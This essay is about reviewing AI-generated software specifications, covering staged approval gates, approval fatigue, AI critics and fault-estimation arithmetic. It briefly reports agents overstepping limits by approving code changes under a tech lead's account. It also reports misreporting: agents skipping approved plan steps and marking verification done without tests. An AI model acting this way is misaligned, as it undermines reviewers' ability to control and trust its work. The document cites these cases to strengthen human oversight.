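AI reviewers have become good at finding bugs in code. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, built a benchmark from bugs that people had found and fixed, with 1,000 tasks from open-source projects and 800 from private ones at a large company. For each task, an agent reviews the change that contained the bug, without being told there is one, and ranks its findings by severity. Three other models then decide whether any finding matches the known bug.

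On the open-source tasks, the best agent, which used Claude Opus 5, listed the known bug among its top five findings 71.9% of the time. The figure for Opus 4.6 five months earlier was 47.7%, so the current figure is probably higher than 71.9%. Agents were less likely to find bugs that human reviewers had missed at first. The best agent found 64.2% of those, compared with 79.6% of the bugs that people caught during review.

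Performance was up to 25.5% lower on the private projects, partly because more of their bugs required knowledge of the project to recognise. Specifications are probably more like the private projects than the open-source ones, since the information needed to see that a rule is wrong is often not in the document. The benchmark also counts only known bugs, so it doesn't measure how often the agents raised false alarms.

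AI reviewers can burden engineers with false alarms. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that models often rejected correct code when asked to judge whether it met its requirements, explain the verdict and propose a fix. The paper recommends testing the proposed fix alongside the original code. An engineer can't run a specification, but can ask the AI for a concrete situation in which the old and proposed rules give different results, then decide which result is better.

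### People working with AI critics

Good critiques don't necessarily make people better reviewers. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which expert developers received AI-written code reviews. The developers found more minor problems but no more serious ones, and they didn't save time or become more confident. The AI reviews had redirected their attention, which supports having engineers do their own reading before they see AI criticism.

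Earlier experiments were more encouraging, but their results are out of date because the models were so much weaker. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI had people look for flaws in summaries, and those who saw a model's critiques found about 50% more. In 2024, McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, trained a model to criticise code. People working with it wrote more thorough critiques than people working alone, and invented fewer problems than the model did by itself.

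In a related method called debate, two models argue for opposing answers and a person decides. Khan and colleagues (2024) tested it with questions about stories that the judges could not read. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% when they had only the question. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues had found no benefit from showing people opposing arguments about similar questions, but people, not models, wrote those arguments.

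In Khan's experiment, the debaters could quote from the story, and software marked which quotations were genuine. Two models debating whether an active lease should block a deletion would have no such text to quote. Their debate could still help the engineer by raising a case such as the sold building. But choosing the more convincing side would mean deciding what owners want without asking any of them.

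### Comparing several models' acceptance criteria

A more modest use of several models is to have each write its own version. *Validating Multi-Model AI-Generated Acceptance Criteria in Requirements Engineering* (Abbasi, Ihantola and colleagues, 2026) presents a prototype that does this for requirements rather than code. A person enters a user story, and up to four models write acceptance criteria for it from the same prompt. The person compares the lists side by side and selects criteria, edits them or asks for new ones. The criteria become final only when the person submits them. The software records the models' drafts, the person's changes and the final version.

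It can also add examples from other projects to the prompt and show the person which ones it used. Those examples might suggest a forgotten case, but they are not evidence of what this project needs.

The prototype's main benefit may be that it makes differences easy to see. Abbasi and colleagues don't claim that it makes the criteria more accurate. For the deletion feature, three models might block deletion while leases are active and the fourth might hide the property but keep the leases. The engineer should ask an owner which behavior they want rather than go with the majority, because the lone version could easily be the right one. If all four block the deletion, the engineer won't see from the comparison that there is anything to ask, even though all four could be wrong. In Dai and colleagues' example, eight of the formal specifications made the same mistake.

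### Using what the models write

An engineer can check each statement from a model. The engineer should check it with a person or against a document or a worked case, because another opinion from a model would also need checking.

| What a model writes | How to check it |
|---|---|
| The 10 MB limit keeps storage costs down. | Work out what 25 MB photos would add to the storage bill. |
| Two rules contradict each other. | Find a situation in which the software cannot obey both. |
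| The lease rule stops owners from removing buildings they have sold. | Follow the rule for a sold building, then ask an owner whether the result is acceptable. |
| A repair contractor needs the tenant's number until the job is closed. | Ask a contractor when they last call the tenant. |

The engineer can ignore any statement by the AI that would not affect the approval. If a statement would affect the approval but nobody can check it, the engineer should treat the clause as if the AI had not made the statement.

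The engineer should ask an AI critic for the strongest objection to each important rule, and ask it to describe a specific person in a specific situation whom the rule would harm or obstruct. Asking whether the specification is good invites a general verdict. For the lease rule, a useful answer would be the owner who has sold a building. The engineer can then ask for the best defence of the rule, perhaps that somebody has to transfer the tenants' deposits before the record disappears. A model told to object will nearly always produce an objection, so an objection alone doesn't show that the rule is flawed. The engineer has to judge whether the situation could happen and whether anyone would mind.

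The second model should receive the original need, in the words of the people who stated it, before it sees the specification. It can then list the situations the software has to handle without following the first model's outline. After that, it should receive the specification and compare it with the list. The engineer also has to make sure that the whole document reaches the second model. Xu and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents*, found that an earlier version of their software would count a clean verdict as a completed review even if only 1% of the text had reached the reviewer.

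The second model's prompt should leave out the first model's rationale. Yang and colleagues saw review agents miss bugs because they relied on misleading descriptions of the code, and a persuasive defence of the lease rule could mislead a critic in the same way. British bridge designers and their checkers keep their calculations from each other for much the same reason. Without the rationale, the second model will produce some objections that the rationale would have answered, such as a complaint that 10 MB is too small when a storage contract sets that limit. The engineer can avoid these by giving the second model the relevant clause from the contract, but the objection should remain open if nobody can find the clause.

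## Reviewing in stages

Suppose the engineer learns that owners who sell a building only want it off their list and don't need to delete it. If the model has already written the requirements, the design and forty tasks, much of that text describes the wrong feature. The model can rewrite it in minutes, but the engineer has to read it all again. With a release due on Friday, the engineer may settle for a small correction to the lease rule. In a staged review, the model writes one part of the specification, then stops at a gate until a named person approves it. The question about sold buildings could then come up while the document is still half a page long.

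### Four gates

Spec Kit and Kiro already write their documents in roughly this order, although both take the need from the person's prompt without a separate review stage for it. Nobody has tested this exact set of questions, but each question gives the engineer something more specific to decide than whether the document looks good.

| Gate | What the engineer sees | Question to answer | What approval freezes | What sends the work back |
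|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs | Who wants what and why, whom it affects, and which solutions the team considered | Is this the problem people want solved? | The problem, the scope and the general approach | Someone affected disagrees, or nobody asked them |
| Requirements | Rules and examples of behaviour, without technology | If the software did exactly this, who would object? | What people can see and do | A situation from the engineer's own list has a wrong answer or none |
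| Design | The main technical choices, the rejected options, and the existing parts that will change | Can this design meet every requirement without breaking anything else? | Choices that are expensive to reverse, such as how to store the data | The design cannot meet a requirement, or depends on an assumption nobody has checked |
| Tasks | A list of jobs, each with the requirement it serves and a way to check it | Would these jobs, and nothing more, produce what we approved? | The jobs and their checks | A requirement has no job, a job has no requirement, or nobody could run a check |

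On the rental platform, the needs gate starts with the sentence about owners who want to delete properties they no longer manage. The engineer calls two owners. Both have sold buildings with tenants in place and want those buildings off their lists. The team considers deleting the property, transferring it to the buyer, or hiding it from the former owner. It chooses to hide the property and records that it rejected a transfer because few buyers use the platform.

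When the model then writes a rule that blocks the removal of a building with active leases, the engineer can easily reject it because it contradicts a sentence the team has approved. At the design gate, the model proposes a new database field that marks a property as hidden. Its list of affected parts includes the tenants' app, which omits hidden properties, so tenants in a sold building would no longer see their lease. The engineer sends the design back. Later, in the task list, the engineer finds a job that erases hidden properties after a year. It isn't based on any requirement and would erase records the auditor needs, although it looks like sensible housekeeping.

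Once a document is frozen, neither a person nor the model may change it without reopening its gate. If a requirement proves impossible during design, the engineer reopens the requirements gate, and every later approval lapses until someone has checked what the change affects. Fixing the problem only in the design would leave two approved documents that contradict each other.

The gates can have different approvers. Zaninotto (2025), in *Spec-Driven Development: The Waterfall Strikes Back*, complains that catching mistakes in these documents takes a business analyst for the requirements and a developer for the design, and that few people are both. This is a fair criticism of tools that expect one person to approve everything, and a reason to have an owner or product manager approve the requirements and an engineer approve the design.

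Agents should not be able to use an approver's account. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (Abdo and Brom, 2026) cites a study of a fintech startup that had begun to require a review by someone other than the author. Of the next 263 code changes merged into the main version, 71 were approved only by an agent using the tech lead's account.

### What stages add to a single review

People give short documents more attention. Felder, Cena and Chen (2026), in *WAYPOINT*, interviewed ten software practitioners about the plans their coding agents write, and one of them would read at most a page of a plan before accepting it. Reviewing in stages doesn't reduce the total reading and may increase it, but it lets the engineer read the half page that matters most before getting tired.

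The engineer also sees each choice while it is still open. In a finished specification, hiding the property appears as simply how the feature works, so a reader has to imagine the alternatives. At the needs gate, the three options are side by side, and the engineer can choose a different one without redoing any work. An engineer who makes such choices has a much better claim to responsible charge than one who first sees the document at the end.

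The record of rejected options also helps later. In two years, a colleague may suggest transferring sold buildings to their buyers. If the team recorded that it rejected this because few buyers used the platform, the colleague can check how many use it now. Without a record, the team has to repeat the discussion or assume it had a good reason to reject the idea.

A single review of the finished document still has two advantages. A fresh reader hasn't become used to decisions made three weeks earlier, and can see how distant clauses affect each other, such as the rule that erases tenants' records and the rule that keeps backups for a year. If a mistake could do serious harm, the person who guides the model should approve each stage, and then someone who approved none of the stages should read the whole specification.

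### Nine features in a gated workflow

Abdo and Brom describe a workflow of this kind for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The agent starts by interviewing the user, one question per message. It records a single decision with its consequences, the discarded alternatives, and an observable event that should make the team reconsider. For the rental platform, that event might be the share of buyers with accounts reaching a third.

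The agent then writes a specification, a plan and a list of tasks, and the user must approve each document in words before the agent starts the next. Every technical claim in the specification needs a source that the agent has opened. The plan lists the files that will change and the likely side effects, and includes a check for each step. The tasks must make sense to an agent that has seen nothing else.

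Before the user sees a document, an AI reviewer checks it against a fixed list of faults for that stage and grades each finding as blocking, serious or an observation. The agent fixes the blocking faults and passes the other findings to the user.

The November 2026 study covers nine features in seven projects. The features include a numerical solver and a video-analysis program, but five of the nine produced books, a research dossier or a research paper. The agents completed every planned task for five features. Two others were interrupted and two were still in progress. Overall, the agents had completed 288 of 581 planned tasks.

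In 15 of 20 documents, the first automated review reported at least one blocking fault.

| Document | First reviews that reported a blocking fault | Commonest blocking fault across all reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Decision record | 3 of 4 | Two decisions in one record |
| Specification | 4 of 4 | A technical claim without proof |
| Plan | 3 of 4 | A step without a check |
| Task list | 4 of 4 | A check that nobody could run as written |
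| Execution log | 1 of 3 | A change that no task had declared |
| Archive | 0 of 1 | None |

About a quarter of the blocking faults concerned the fit between one stage and the next. Some specifications omitted a decision the user had approved or added a new one, some plans had no step for a requirement, and some tasks left a decision to the agent carrying them out. Reviewers can find such faults much more easily if they have an approved earlier document to compare with.

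The figure of 15 in 20 is weak evidence about software. Reviewer reports survive for only four projects, all of which produced books or research documents. Nobody checked whether the reported faults were real, and the reviewer may have been too strict. It was told that most documents would have no defects, but only 5 of its 111 reports listed none.

The reports suggest that a corrected document needs another review. In three projects, the agent requested 30 further reviews of documents whose latest report had contained no blocking fault. Six of these reviews found one that a revision had introduced or the earlier review had missed.

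Abdo and Brom designed the workflow, ran all the projects themselves, and had Claude Code do much of the analysis. They had no comparison group, so the study can't show that the gates led to better results than a single review at the end would have.

### Planning jointly with an agent

Felder and colleagues compared two ways of reviewing a plan rather than different numbers of gates. Their tool, Waypoint, replaces the long chat message in which a coding agent normally presents its plan. It shows the agent's assumptions and the evidence for each, the main decisions with the rejected alternatives, and what the agent could not inspect. Technical detail is hidden until the developer opens it. The developer can comment on a line, reject an assumption or add a condition the result must meet. The agent then revises the plan, and Waypoint keeps every version.

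Sixteen developers each planned two features for a bookmark manager they had never seen, one feature with Waypoint and the other with their agent's built-in plan mode. Each developer decided when a plan was ready.

| | Built-in plan mode | Waypoint |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent on review and revision | 8.2 minutes | 18.0 minutes |
| Requests, questions and comments | 54 | 83 |
| Of these, about tests or evidence | 6 | 20 |
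| Of these, about what the software must do | 7 | 15 |
| Felt in control (out of 5) | 3.25 | 4.13 |
| Would let the agent carry out the plan unchanged (out of 5) | 3.38 | 3.88 |

With Waypoint, people asked more about behaviour and less about how the agent had laid out the plan. They became more willing to approve, but did no better on a quiz about the plan and the code. The quiz had only three questions and could easily have missed a difference. The study also didn't measure how many faults in the plans people caught, which matters most to an approver. In seven of the 32 sessions, the developer accepted the plan without any requests or comments.

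### How teams use the gates

Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence from ordinary work in *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*. They interviewed 21 practitioners, eight of whom had built tools for spec-driven development, and examined 266 active public repositories as well as Reddit discussions.

They found three workflows among the people they interviewed. The paper assigns all but one participant to a workflow, and the counts below come from its participant lists.

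| Workflow | People | Of these, read specifications in full |
|---|---|---|
| Approve each phase of every change | 7 | 3 |
| Approve the specification, then let agents work | 10 | 3 |
| Specify the whole system before writing code | 3 | 1 |

Even among people who approved every phase, fewer than half read the specifications in full. The others skimmed them or left most of the review to another agent. Those who read everything typically worked in organisations where several people reviewed a specification together, and this group review may have mattered more than the number of approval stages.

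The 266 repositories contain little evidence that a second person read the specifications. A single author wrote each of 98.3% of the specification files. Bots left 68.5% of the comments attached to specific lines, and 210 repositories had no such comments. Teams may discuss specifications outside the repositories, in meetings or elsewhere online. More than three-quarters of the files also came from OpenSpec, a tool that doesn't require approval, so these figures are weak evidence about teams whose tools do.

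Requirements and design are also hard to keep apart. An estimated 77.6% of specifications contain technical detail, based on an AI model's classification of 1,000 of the documents, although the instructions in the most widely used tools are to put it elsewhere. An engineer reviewing requirements may therefore approve a database design in passing, and should move such details to the design document before freezing the requirements.

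Most participants said that specifications made agents more reliable, but they couldn't separate this effect from that of better models. One team on Reddit found that its spec-driven runs took about twice as long and used two to three times as many tokens as direct prompting. After months of use, it could not show that the code was better. Some people found that reading an agent's draft helped them discover what they had not yet decided, but this benefit depends on reading the draft while the decision is still open. No participant described a tool that offered alternative designs or kept the rejected ones, so records like Abdo and Brom's appear to be uncommon.

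### When approval becomes routine

A team that puts ten features through four gates each month makes at least forty approvals. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) uses the term "approval fatigue" for people approving by reflex because they see so many requests. In interviews by Felder and colleagues, one practitioner said that repeated confirmations had taught them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes".

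*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) looked for this effect in code review. The study followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests between January and July 2025. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of their reviews to 36.8% in the second. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over those months, so reviewers had not simply become more lenient overall.

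Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation, but they acknowledge that the agents may have improved, which would make more approvals reasonable. The drop in comments fits both explanations, because reviewers also write less when they find fewer problems. People may also be shifting their attention rather than paying less of it. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced users of Claude Code turned on automatic approval more often than other users, but also interrupted the agent more often.

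Routine approval is easiest to detect from timing. The typical Kiro requirements document in Agarwal and colleagues' repositories is 877 words long and takes nearly four minutes to read. Someone who approves it after forty seconds hasn't read it. A long run of approvals without a question or change is a weaker sign, since the drafts may have been good. Yu and colleagues suggest having a second person inspect such runs and rotating reviewers.

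A team can also replace the approve button with a short written answer. At the needs gate, the approver might have to name the owner they spoke to. At the requirements gate, they could describe the situation that came closest to breaking a rule. Removing unnecessary gates also helps, because people can save their attention for decisions that are harmful or hard to undo.

### An early mistake that later gates confirm

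If the needs gate had approved deletion instead of hiding, the requirements would describe deletion, the design would provide it and the tasks would build it. At each later gate, the engineer would find that the new document matched the last one. Agarwal and colleagues warn that when one agent writes the specification, the code and the tests, a single misunderstanding can spread to all three, and the tests will then pass.

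This failure is hard to notice because the reviews go smoothly. One sign is that people answer an objection with "we already approved that" instead of a reason. Another is that every question after the needs gate is about wording or technology rather than the people who will use the feature. The team often finds out only when an owner tries the software.

The missing fact may be undocumented, or the agent may overlook it. A practitioner interviewed by Felder and colleagues described a plan that depended on a connection the company's network didn't allow. The agent had overlooked the restriction, which was recorded deep in another team's wiki.

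To guard against this, the engineer should compare each document with the original need as well as with the previous stage, and work through the same situations at every gate. It also helps if the design gate includes someone who did not approve the needs. Like the checker of a British bridge, that person must be free to report that the agreed starting point is wrong. The team should treat reopening a gate as normal work.

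### A plan the agent does not follow

An engineer who approves a plan still has to check the result, because the agent may not follow the plan. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) covers 21,120 runs in which an agent tried to fix reported bugs, using four models and eight variations on a plan, including no plan. The standard plan was to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, change the code and test the change. In one failed run, the agent found the file, edited it and submitted the result without reproducing the bug or testing the change.

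Some models followed the plan more closely than others, and all of them fixed more bugs when they followed it. Repeating the plan every five steps kept them closer to it and improved the results. A poor plan gave worse results than no plan, which is a reason not to approve a doubtful one just to keep work moving. These were general plans for repairing bugs, and the models are now old, so current agents may follow a detailed specification more closely.

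Felder and colleagues had agents carry out all 32 plans from their experiment and traced 51 requests that developers had added to the plans. The agents met 31 of 33 requests in the Waypoint plans and 11 of 18 in the others. Part of the difference may come from Waypoint's requirement that the agent attach evidence to each condition it marks as met, but the two sets of requests also differed in kind.

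Every implementation passed the researchers' tests, including one in which the agent had left out the planned changes to the web and mobile versions, so passing tests is poor evidence that the agent followed the plan. A task marked complete with no evidence attached is a more reliable sign of trouble. Zaninotto saw an agent mark its verification task as done after writing instructions for manual testing but no automated tests. Before release, the engineer should be able to trace each approved requirement to a test, a screenshot or a person who tried it.

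### Is this the waterfall method again?

In the waterfall method, a team finishes the requirements, then the design, then the code, and tests the software at the end. Programmers largely turned against it because people often discover what they want only by using something. By the time they can use the software, the team may have spent a year building from requirements that were wrong from the start.

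Zaninotto argues that spec-driven development revives this mistake. When a developer asked Spec Kit to show the current date in a time-tracking app, it produced eight files with 1,300 lines of text. The technical documents already contained code, so developers had to review code both before and after the agent ran. Agarwal and colleagues also heard that in existing systems a specification can grow larger than the code. A team can spot this failure by counting lines, or by noticing that reviewers ask to see the code because it would be quicker to read.

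Zaninotto would instead pick the riskiest assumption about the product, build the simplest experiment that tests it, and repeat. Zaninotto built a 3D sculpting tool this way in about ten hours, without using a specification or looking at the code. Böckeler also trusts small, iterative steps more than a long design written in advance.

Brooker (2026) replies in *Spec Driven Development isn’t Waterfall* that teams don't have to write the whole specification first, and probably shouldn't. In Brooker's account, a team writes a little of the specification, has the agent build it, and keeps revising the specification as it learns from users. Brooker is an engineer at Amazon Web Services and writes for the Kiro blog, so this is partly a defence of the company's own product.

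The reply is sound if teams work that way, and the evidence on whether they do is mixed. In the repositories Agarwal and colleagues studied, 81.5% of specification files had only one recorded version. But the count misses revisions made before someone moved a file, and it includes many files that describe a single change and that teams never meant to update. Teams had revised just over half of OpenSpec's descriptions of current features, which they are supposed to keep up to date. The waterfall criticism applies most clearly to the three participants who specified whole systems, sometimes over months, before writing code.

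A team can use gates and still get from a need to working software quickly. It can take one small feature, such as hiding a property, through all four gates in a day, release it to three owners, and start again from their feedback. It can also have the model build a rough, throwaway version for the needs gate, since showing an owner a screen is often the quickest way to find out what they meant.

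Experiments work less well where a mistake is permanent. A team can try three ways of hiding a property and choose the best one, but it can't learn by trial and error how long to keep tenants' records if each error erases some of them.

### When one review is enough

Many changes need only one review instead of four gates. One review is enough if the engineer can read the whole specification carefully in one sitting, already knows what people want, and could undo the change within a day. The design should also contain no choice that would be hard to reverse. Raising the photo size limit from 10 MB to 25 MB would usually qualify.

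Most practitioners in Agarwal and colleagues' study already skip specifications for small jobs, and many base that decision on the size of the job. Harm and reversibility are better guides, since a one-line change to the rule that erases old records could do permanent damage.

A team can hold two reviews instead of one or four, covering needs and requirements in the first and design and tasks in the second. Two reviews suit a feature that is new to users but technically ordinary, such as letting tenants report a broken boiler with a photo.

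When a repair is urgent, such as when the payment page is down, an engineer should make it first and review it afterwards. Someone still has to update the specification, or the next model to read it may restore the old behaviour.

The engineer can start with a single review and add a gate if one proves necessary. If the engineer can't judge the design without first asking an owner what they want, the engineer should stop reading, agree on the need with the owner, and have the model rewrite the rest of the specification.

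## What a clean review shows and what to write in the approval

A clean review reports no serious fault, either because the specification has none or because the reviewer missed one. The approver needs some idea of how likely each explanation is, and a short calculation provides it, even if the inputs are guesses.

### From 30% to 23%

Suppose three in ten of a team's past specifications turned out to have a serious fault, and nothing suggests that the new one is better or worse. The reviewer can follow 60% of it and catches half of the serious faults in that part. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that a faulty specification has only one serious fault, which is equally likely to be anywhere in the text, and that the reviewer never objects to a sound specification. For 1,000 specifications, the results would be:

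| | Clean review | Fault reported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty specification | 210 | 90 | 300 |
| Sound specification | 700 | 0 | 700 |
| Total | 910 | 90 | 1,000 |

Of the 300 faulty specifications, 180 have the fault in the part the reviewer can follow, and the reviewer catches 90 of those. The other 210 faulty specifications and all 700 sound ones get a clean review. So 210 of the 910 specifications with a clean review, or 23%, are faulty.

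The general formula uses p, the chance of a serious fault before the review, and m, the chance that the review misses a fault that is there:

> m = 1 − (share of faults in the part the reviewer follows × share of those the reviewer catches)
>
> chance of a fault after a clean review = p × m ÷ (p × m + 1 − p)

In the example, m = 1 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7, and the chance is 0.21 ÷ 0.91, or about 23%. This applies Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) derives an equivalent result for AI answers that people release without review, and warns against comparing improvements between groups with different starting error rates. The same review would lower a 60% chance to 51%, but a 5% chance only to 3.6%.

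The review achieves so little mainly because the reviewer can't follow 40% of the specification. Even if the reviewer caught every fault in the other 60%, there would still be a 15% chance of a serious fault.

Faults may also be more common in the part the reviewer can't follow, because nobody corrected the model while it was drafting that part. If 80% of serious faults are there, the review catches only 0.2 × 0.5 = 10% of them, and m rises to 0.9. A clean review then lowers the chance of a serious fault from 30% to 28%, so the approver learns almost nothing from it.

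### Adding a second check

Suppose the team also runs a test that catches 70% of serious faults. If the test is independent of the review, it catches 70% of the 210 faults the reviewer missed, which leaves 63. The chance that a specification that passes both checks has a serious fault is 63 ÷ 763, or about 8%.

It is a strong assumption that the reading and the test miss faults independently. An engineer who writes the test cases after reading the specification will probably miss the same faults in both. The relevant figure is the share of the reviewer's missed faults that the test catches, which may be well below 70%.

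| Share of the missed faults that the test catches | Chance that both checks miss a fault | Chance of a fault after both |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.21 | 8% |
| 57% | 0.30 | 11% |
| 20% | 0.56 | 19% |
| None | 0.70 | 23% |

In the second row, the test still catches 70% of all serious faults, but these include every fault the reviewer would have caught. The review then adds nothing, and the test alone would have lowered the chance to 11%. The last two rows describe a test that is worse than the team believed, perhaps because the 70% estimate came from faults that were easy to find.

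Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modeling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, showed that the value of combining methods depends on how they are related as well as on how good each one is. For example, in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers for AI systems to find. The best system caught 71 and the systems together caught 93, but running the same model three times caught no additional errors.

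Using more AI systems to review a specification does not always help much. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI judges made such similar mistakes that they were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges.

A team can also start by deciding what chance of a remaining serious fault it will accept. To lower the chance from 30% to 5%, its checks together have to catch about 88% of serious faults.

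### Planting known faults

The catch rates so far have been guesses. *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) cites a literature review in which inspections found an average of 57% of the defects in code and design documents. That is a reasonable starting point, but a team can measure its own rate by planting faults.

A colleague copies an old specification and plants 20 serious faults throughout the copy. The reviewer examines it as usual, and the colleague counts how many of the planted faults the reviewer finds. If the reviewer finds ten, the catch rate is 50% for the whole document, including the parts the reviewer couldn't follow, so this one number replaces both guesses in the formula. With p at 30%, a clean review would leave an 18% chance of a serious fault.

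Twenty faults give only a rough measurement. The reviewer's true detection rate could reasonably be anywhere from 27% to 73%. The chance that a fault remains after a clean review would be 24% at the lowest rate and 10% at the highest. The team can narrow this range by repeating the exercise with other documents.

The team can also run its tests against the same 20 faults and count how many both checks miss. If they miss four, m is 4 ÷ 20 = 0.2 and the remaining chance is about 8%. The checks don't need to be independent, because the count already includes any overlap in what they miss.

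The result depends heavily on which faults the colleague plants. Litvak's first set of errors was so basic that the AI systems caught nearly all of them. To make the errors harder to catch, Litvak had to delete text as well as insert mistakes, and the seven errors that no system caught were all deletions. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), most systems also caught more errors when the errors were more blatant. The faults planted in a specification should therefore include missing rules, such as the rule for who may see the photos.

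The best faults to plant are ones that got past an earlier review and were discovered later. Faults the colleague invents will probably be too easy to find. In 1972, the software engineer Harlan Mills proposed planting faults to estimate how many real ones a program contained. If testers found half of the planted faults and four real ones, the program probably contained about eight real ones. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) cites the objection that planted faults are much easier to find than real ones. If so, the testers found less than half of the real faults, and there were more than eight.

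Some test documents should contain no planted faults, because a reviewer who objects to everything would catch every planted fault. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026) describes a trial with 65 planted defects and 69 harmless changes to scientific code. Depending on the model, AI reviewers detected 31 to 46 of the 47 defects that reached them and rejected 0 to 40 of the harmless changes. The models that detected the most defects also rejected the most harmless changes, although most of their objections pointed to real weaknesses.

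Frequent false alarms also make a clean review less reassuring. If the reviewer in the first example wrongly objected to one in five sound specifications, only 560 sound ones would get a clean review. The chance of a fault after a clean review would then be 210 ÷ 770, or 27%.

### Estimating unfound faults from the overlap

Two reviewers can also estimate how many faults they have missed by comparing their lists. The method, called capture-recapture, comes from ecology, where researchers catch some animals, mark and release them, and later catch another group. If many animals in the second group have marks, the population is probably small.

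Suppose one reviewer finds 12 faults and a second finds 10, with six in common. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's faults. If the second reviewer also found half of all the faults, there are about 20 in total. Together the reviewers found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different faults, so about four have not been found.

> estimated total = faults on the first list × faults on the second list ÷ faults on both
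>
> 12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20

This calculation assumes that the reviewers work separately and that every fault is equally easy to find. A small difference in the overlap can change the result a lot. If only three faults had been found by both reviewers, the estimated total would be 40, of which they would have found 19.

Douglas Chapman's version of the formula adds one to each count and subtracts one at the end to correct a bias in small samples. Here it gives (13 × 11 ÷ 7) − 1, or about 19. In *Confidence intervals for capture-recapture estimations in software inspections*, Thelin, Petersson and Runeson (2002) recommend reporting a range instead of a single figure. The usual approximation gives a total between 16 and 25, so these reviewers may have missed anywhere from zero to nine faults.

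### How well the estimates have worked

Software researchers have tested capture-recapture for decades. An early trial covered 13 reviews of feature requirements and designs, but according to *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), nobody knew how many faults those documents contained.

Briand and colleagues had better data, from software professionals at NASA who had each worked alone to inspect requirements documents with known faults. The researchers combined the reviewers' fault lists to simulate teams of different sizes. The estimates were usually too low, and no version of the method was accurate enough with fewer than four reviewers. With four or five, the versions that allowed some faults to be harder to find than others typically missed the true total by 5% to 16%. Briand, El Emam and Freimut (1998) later warned in *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture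 Models and the Detection Profile Method* that the estimates were occasionally far too high or too low, which could stop people trusting them at all.

Few teams can spare four reviewers for one specification, so El-Emam and Laitenberger simulated inspections with only two. They tested whether the estimate would lead to the right decision about inspecting the document again. Chapman's formula did better than never inspecting again in most of their 48 scenarios, but it could still do badly. In one scenario, both reviewers had average ability, a third of the faults were very hard to find, and the goal was to find at least 57% of all faults. The formula led to the right decision 22% of the time, compared with 12% for never inspecting again.

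*Evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating the abundance of naturally-occurring defects* (Walia and Carver, 2008) tested the models on requirements documents from a university course, which contained real faults made by their writers. The estimates of the number of faults were too low after one inspection and too high after two, but still helped in deciding whether to inspect again. A review, *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, 2004), concluded that more experience of using the method in practice was still needed.

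### Why shared blind spots make the estimate too low

Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam (1995), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, attribute the low estimates to assumptions that software development doesn't fully meet. One is that either reviewer could find any of the faults.

Suppose the specification in the example has another ten faults, all concerning tenants' deposits, which neither reviewer knows anything about. Their lists still contain 12 and 10 faults with six in common, so they still estimate a total of 20. The real total is 30, so they have missed 14 faults instead of four.

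Differences in how hard faults are to find have a similar effect. If a document has 10 obvious faults and 20 obscure ones, both reviewers will find mostly the obvious ones. Their lists will look alike, and they will conclude that few faults remain.

For this reason, two reviewers from the same team, or two AI models with similar training, are a poor choice for this method. But the two reviewers shouldn't look for different kinds of fault either. If one looks only for missing permissions and the other only for contradictions, their lists will hardly overlap even if together they have found every fault. A team that divides the work this way should estimate its catch rate with planted faults instead.

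After two clean reviews, an approver also can't use capture-recapture to estimate the number of serious faults directly. With no serious faults on either list, the basic formula divides by zero. Chapman's formula gives a total of zero, but it would give the same result if neither reviewer had read the document. The reviewers can still compare the minor faults they found. If each found a dozen and only two faults are on both lists, they probably read less thoroughly than they thought, and the approver should give less weight to the clean result.

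### Four decisions

After the reviews and tests, the approver can choose among four decisions.

| Decision | When it fits | Example from the rental platform |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | Someone understands every clause that could do serious harm, and a good test covers the rest | Two owners agree with the rules for hiding a property, and the address search finds the right buildings |
| Approve with conditions | A known gap remains, and the team can close it before it causes harm | The rule that erases old records stays switched off until somebody has restored a backup |
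| Ask for a simpler design | Nobody can follow or test a part, but a plainer design would meet the same need | The second manager to edit a lease has to read the newer version before saving, so the system never merges edits |
| Refuse | Nobody has settled what people want, or a serious risk remains that no condition or simpler design would remove | The draft deletes sold buildings, and nobody has asked an owner |

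Whether to approve a specification depends on how much harm a fault would do as well as how likely it is. An 8% chance of a fault is acceptable if the fault would put Taskify's columns in the wrong order, but not if it would publish tenants' phone numbers.

If the harm is repairable, the team can estimate whether another check is worth the effort. After the clean review in the first example, the chance of a serious fault is 23%. A test that catches 70% of the remaining faults has a 0.23 × 0.7 = 16% chance of finding one. If repairing the damage from a missed fault would take 50 working days, the test is worth up to eight days of work. This calculation doesn't work for permanent harm, because time saved on other features can't restore a tenant's lost records.

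Conditional approval is the easiest of the four to misuse. "Approved, but someone should look at the backups" will probably lead to a release with untested backups. A condition needs a named person, a result that others can check, and something that prevents the release until that result exists.

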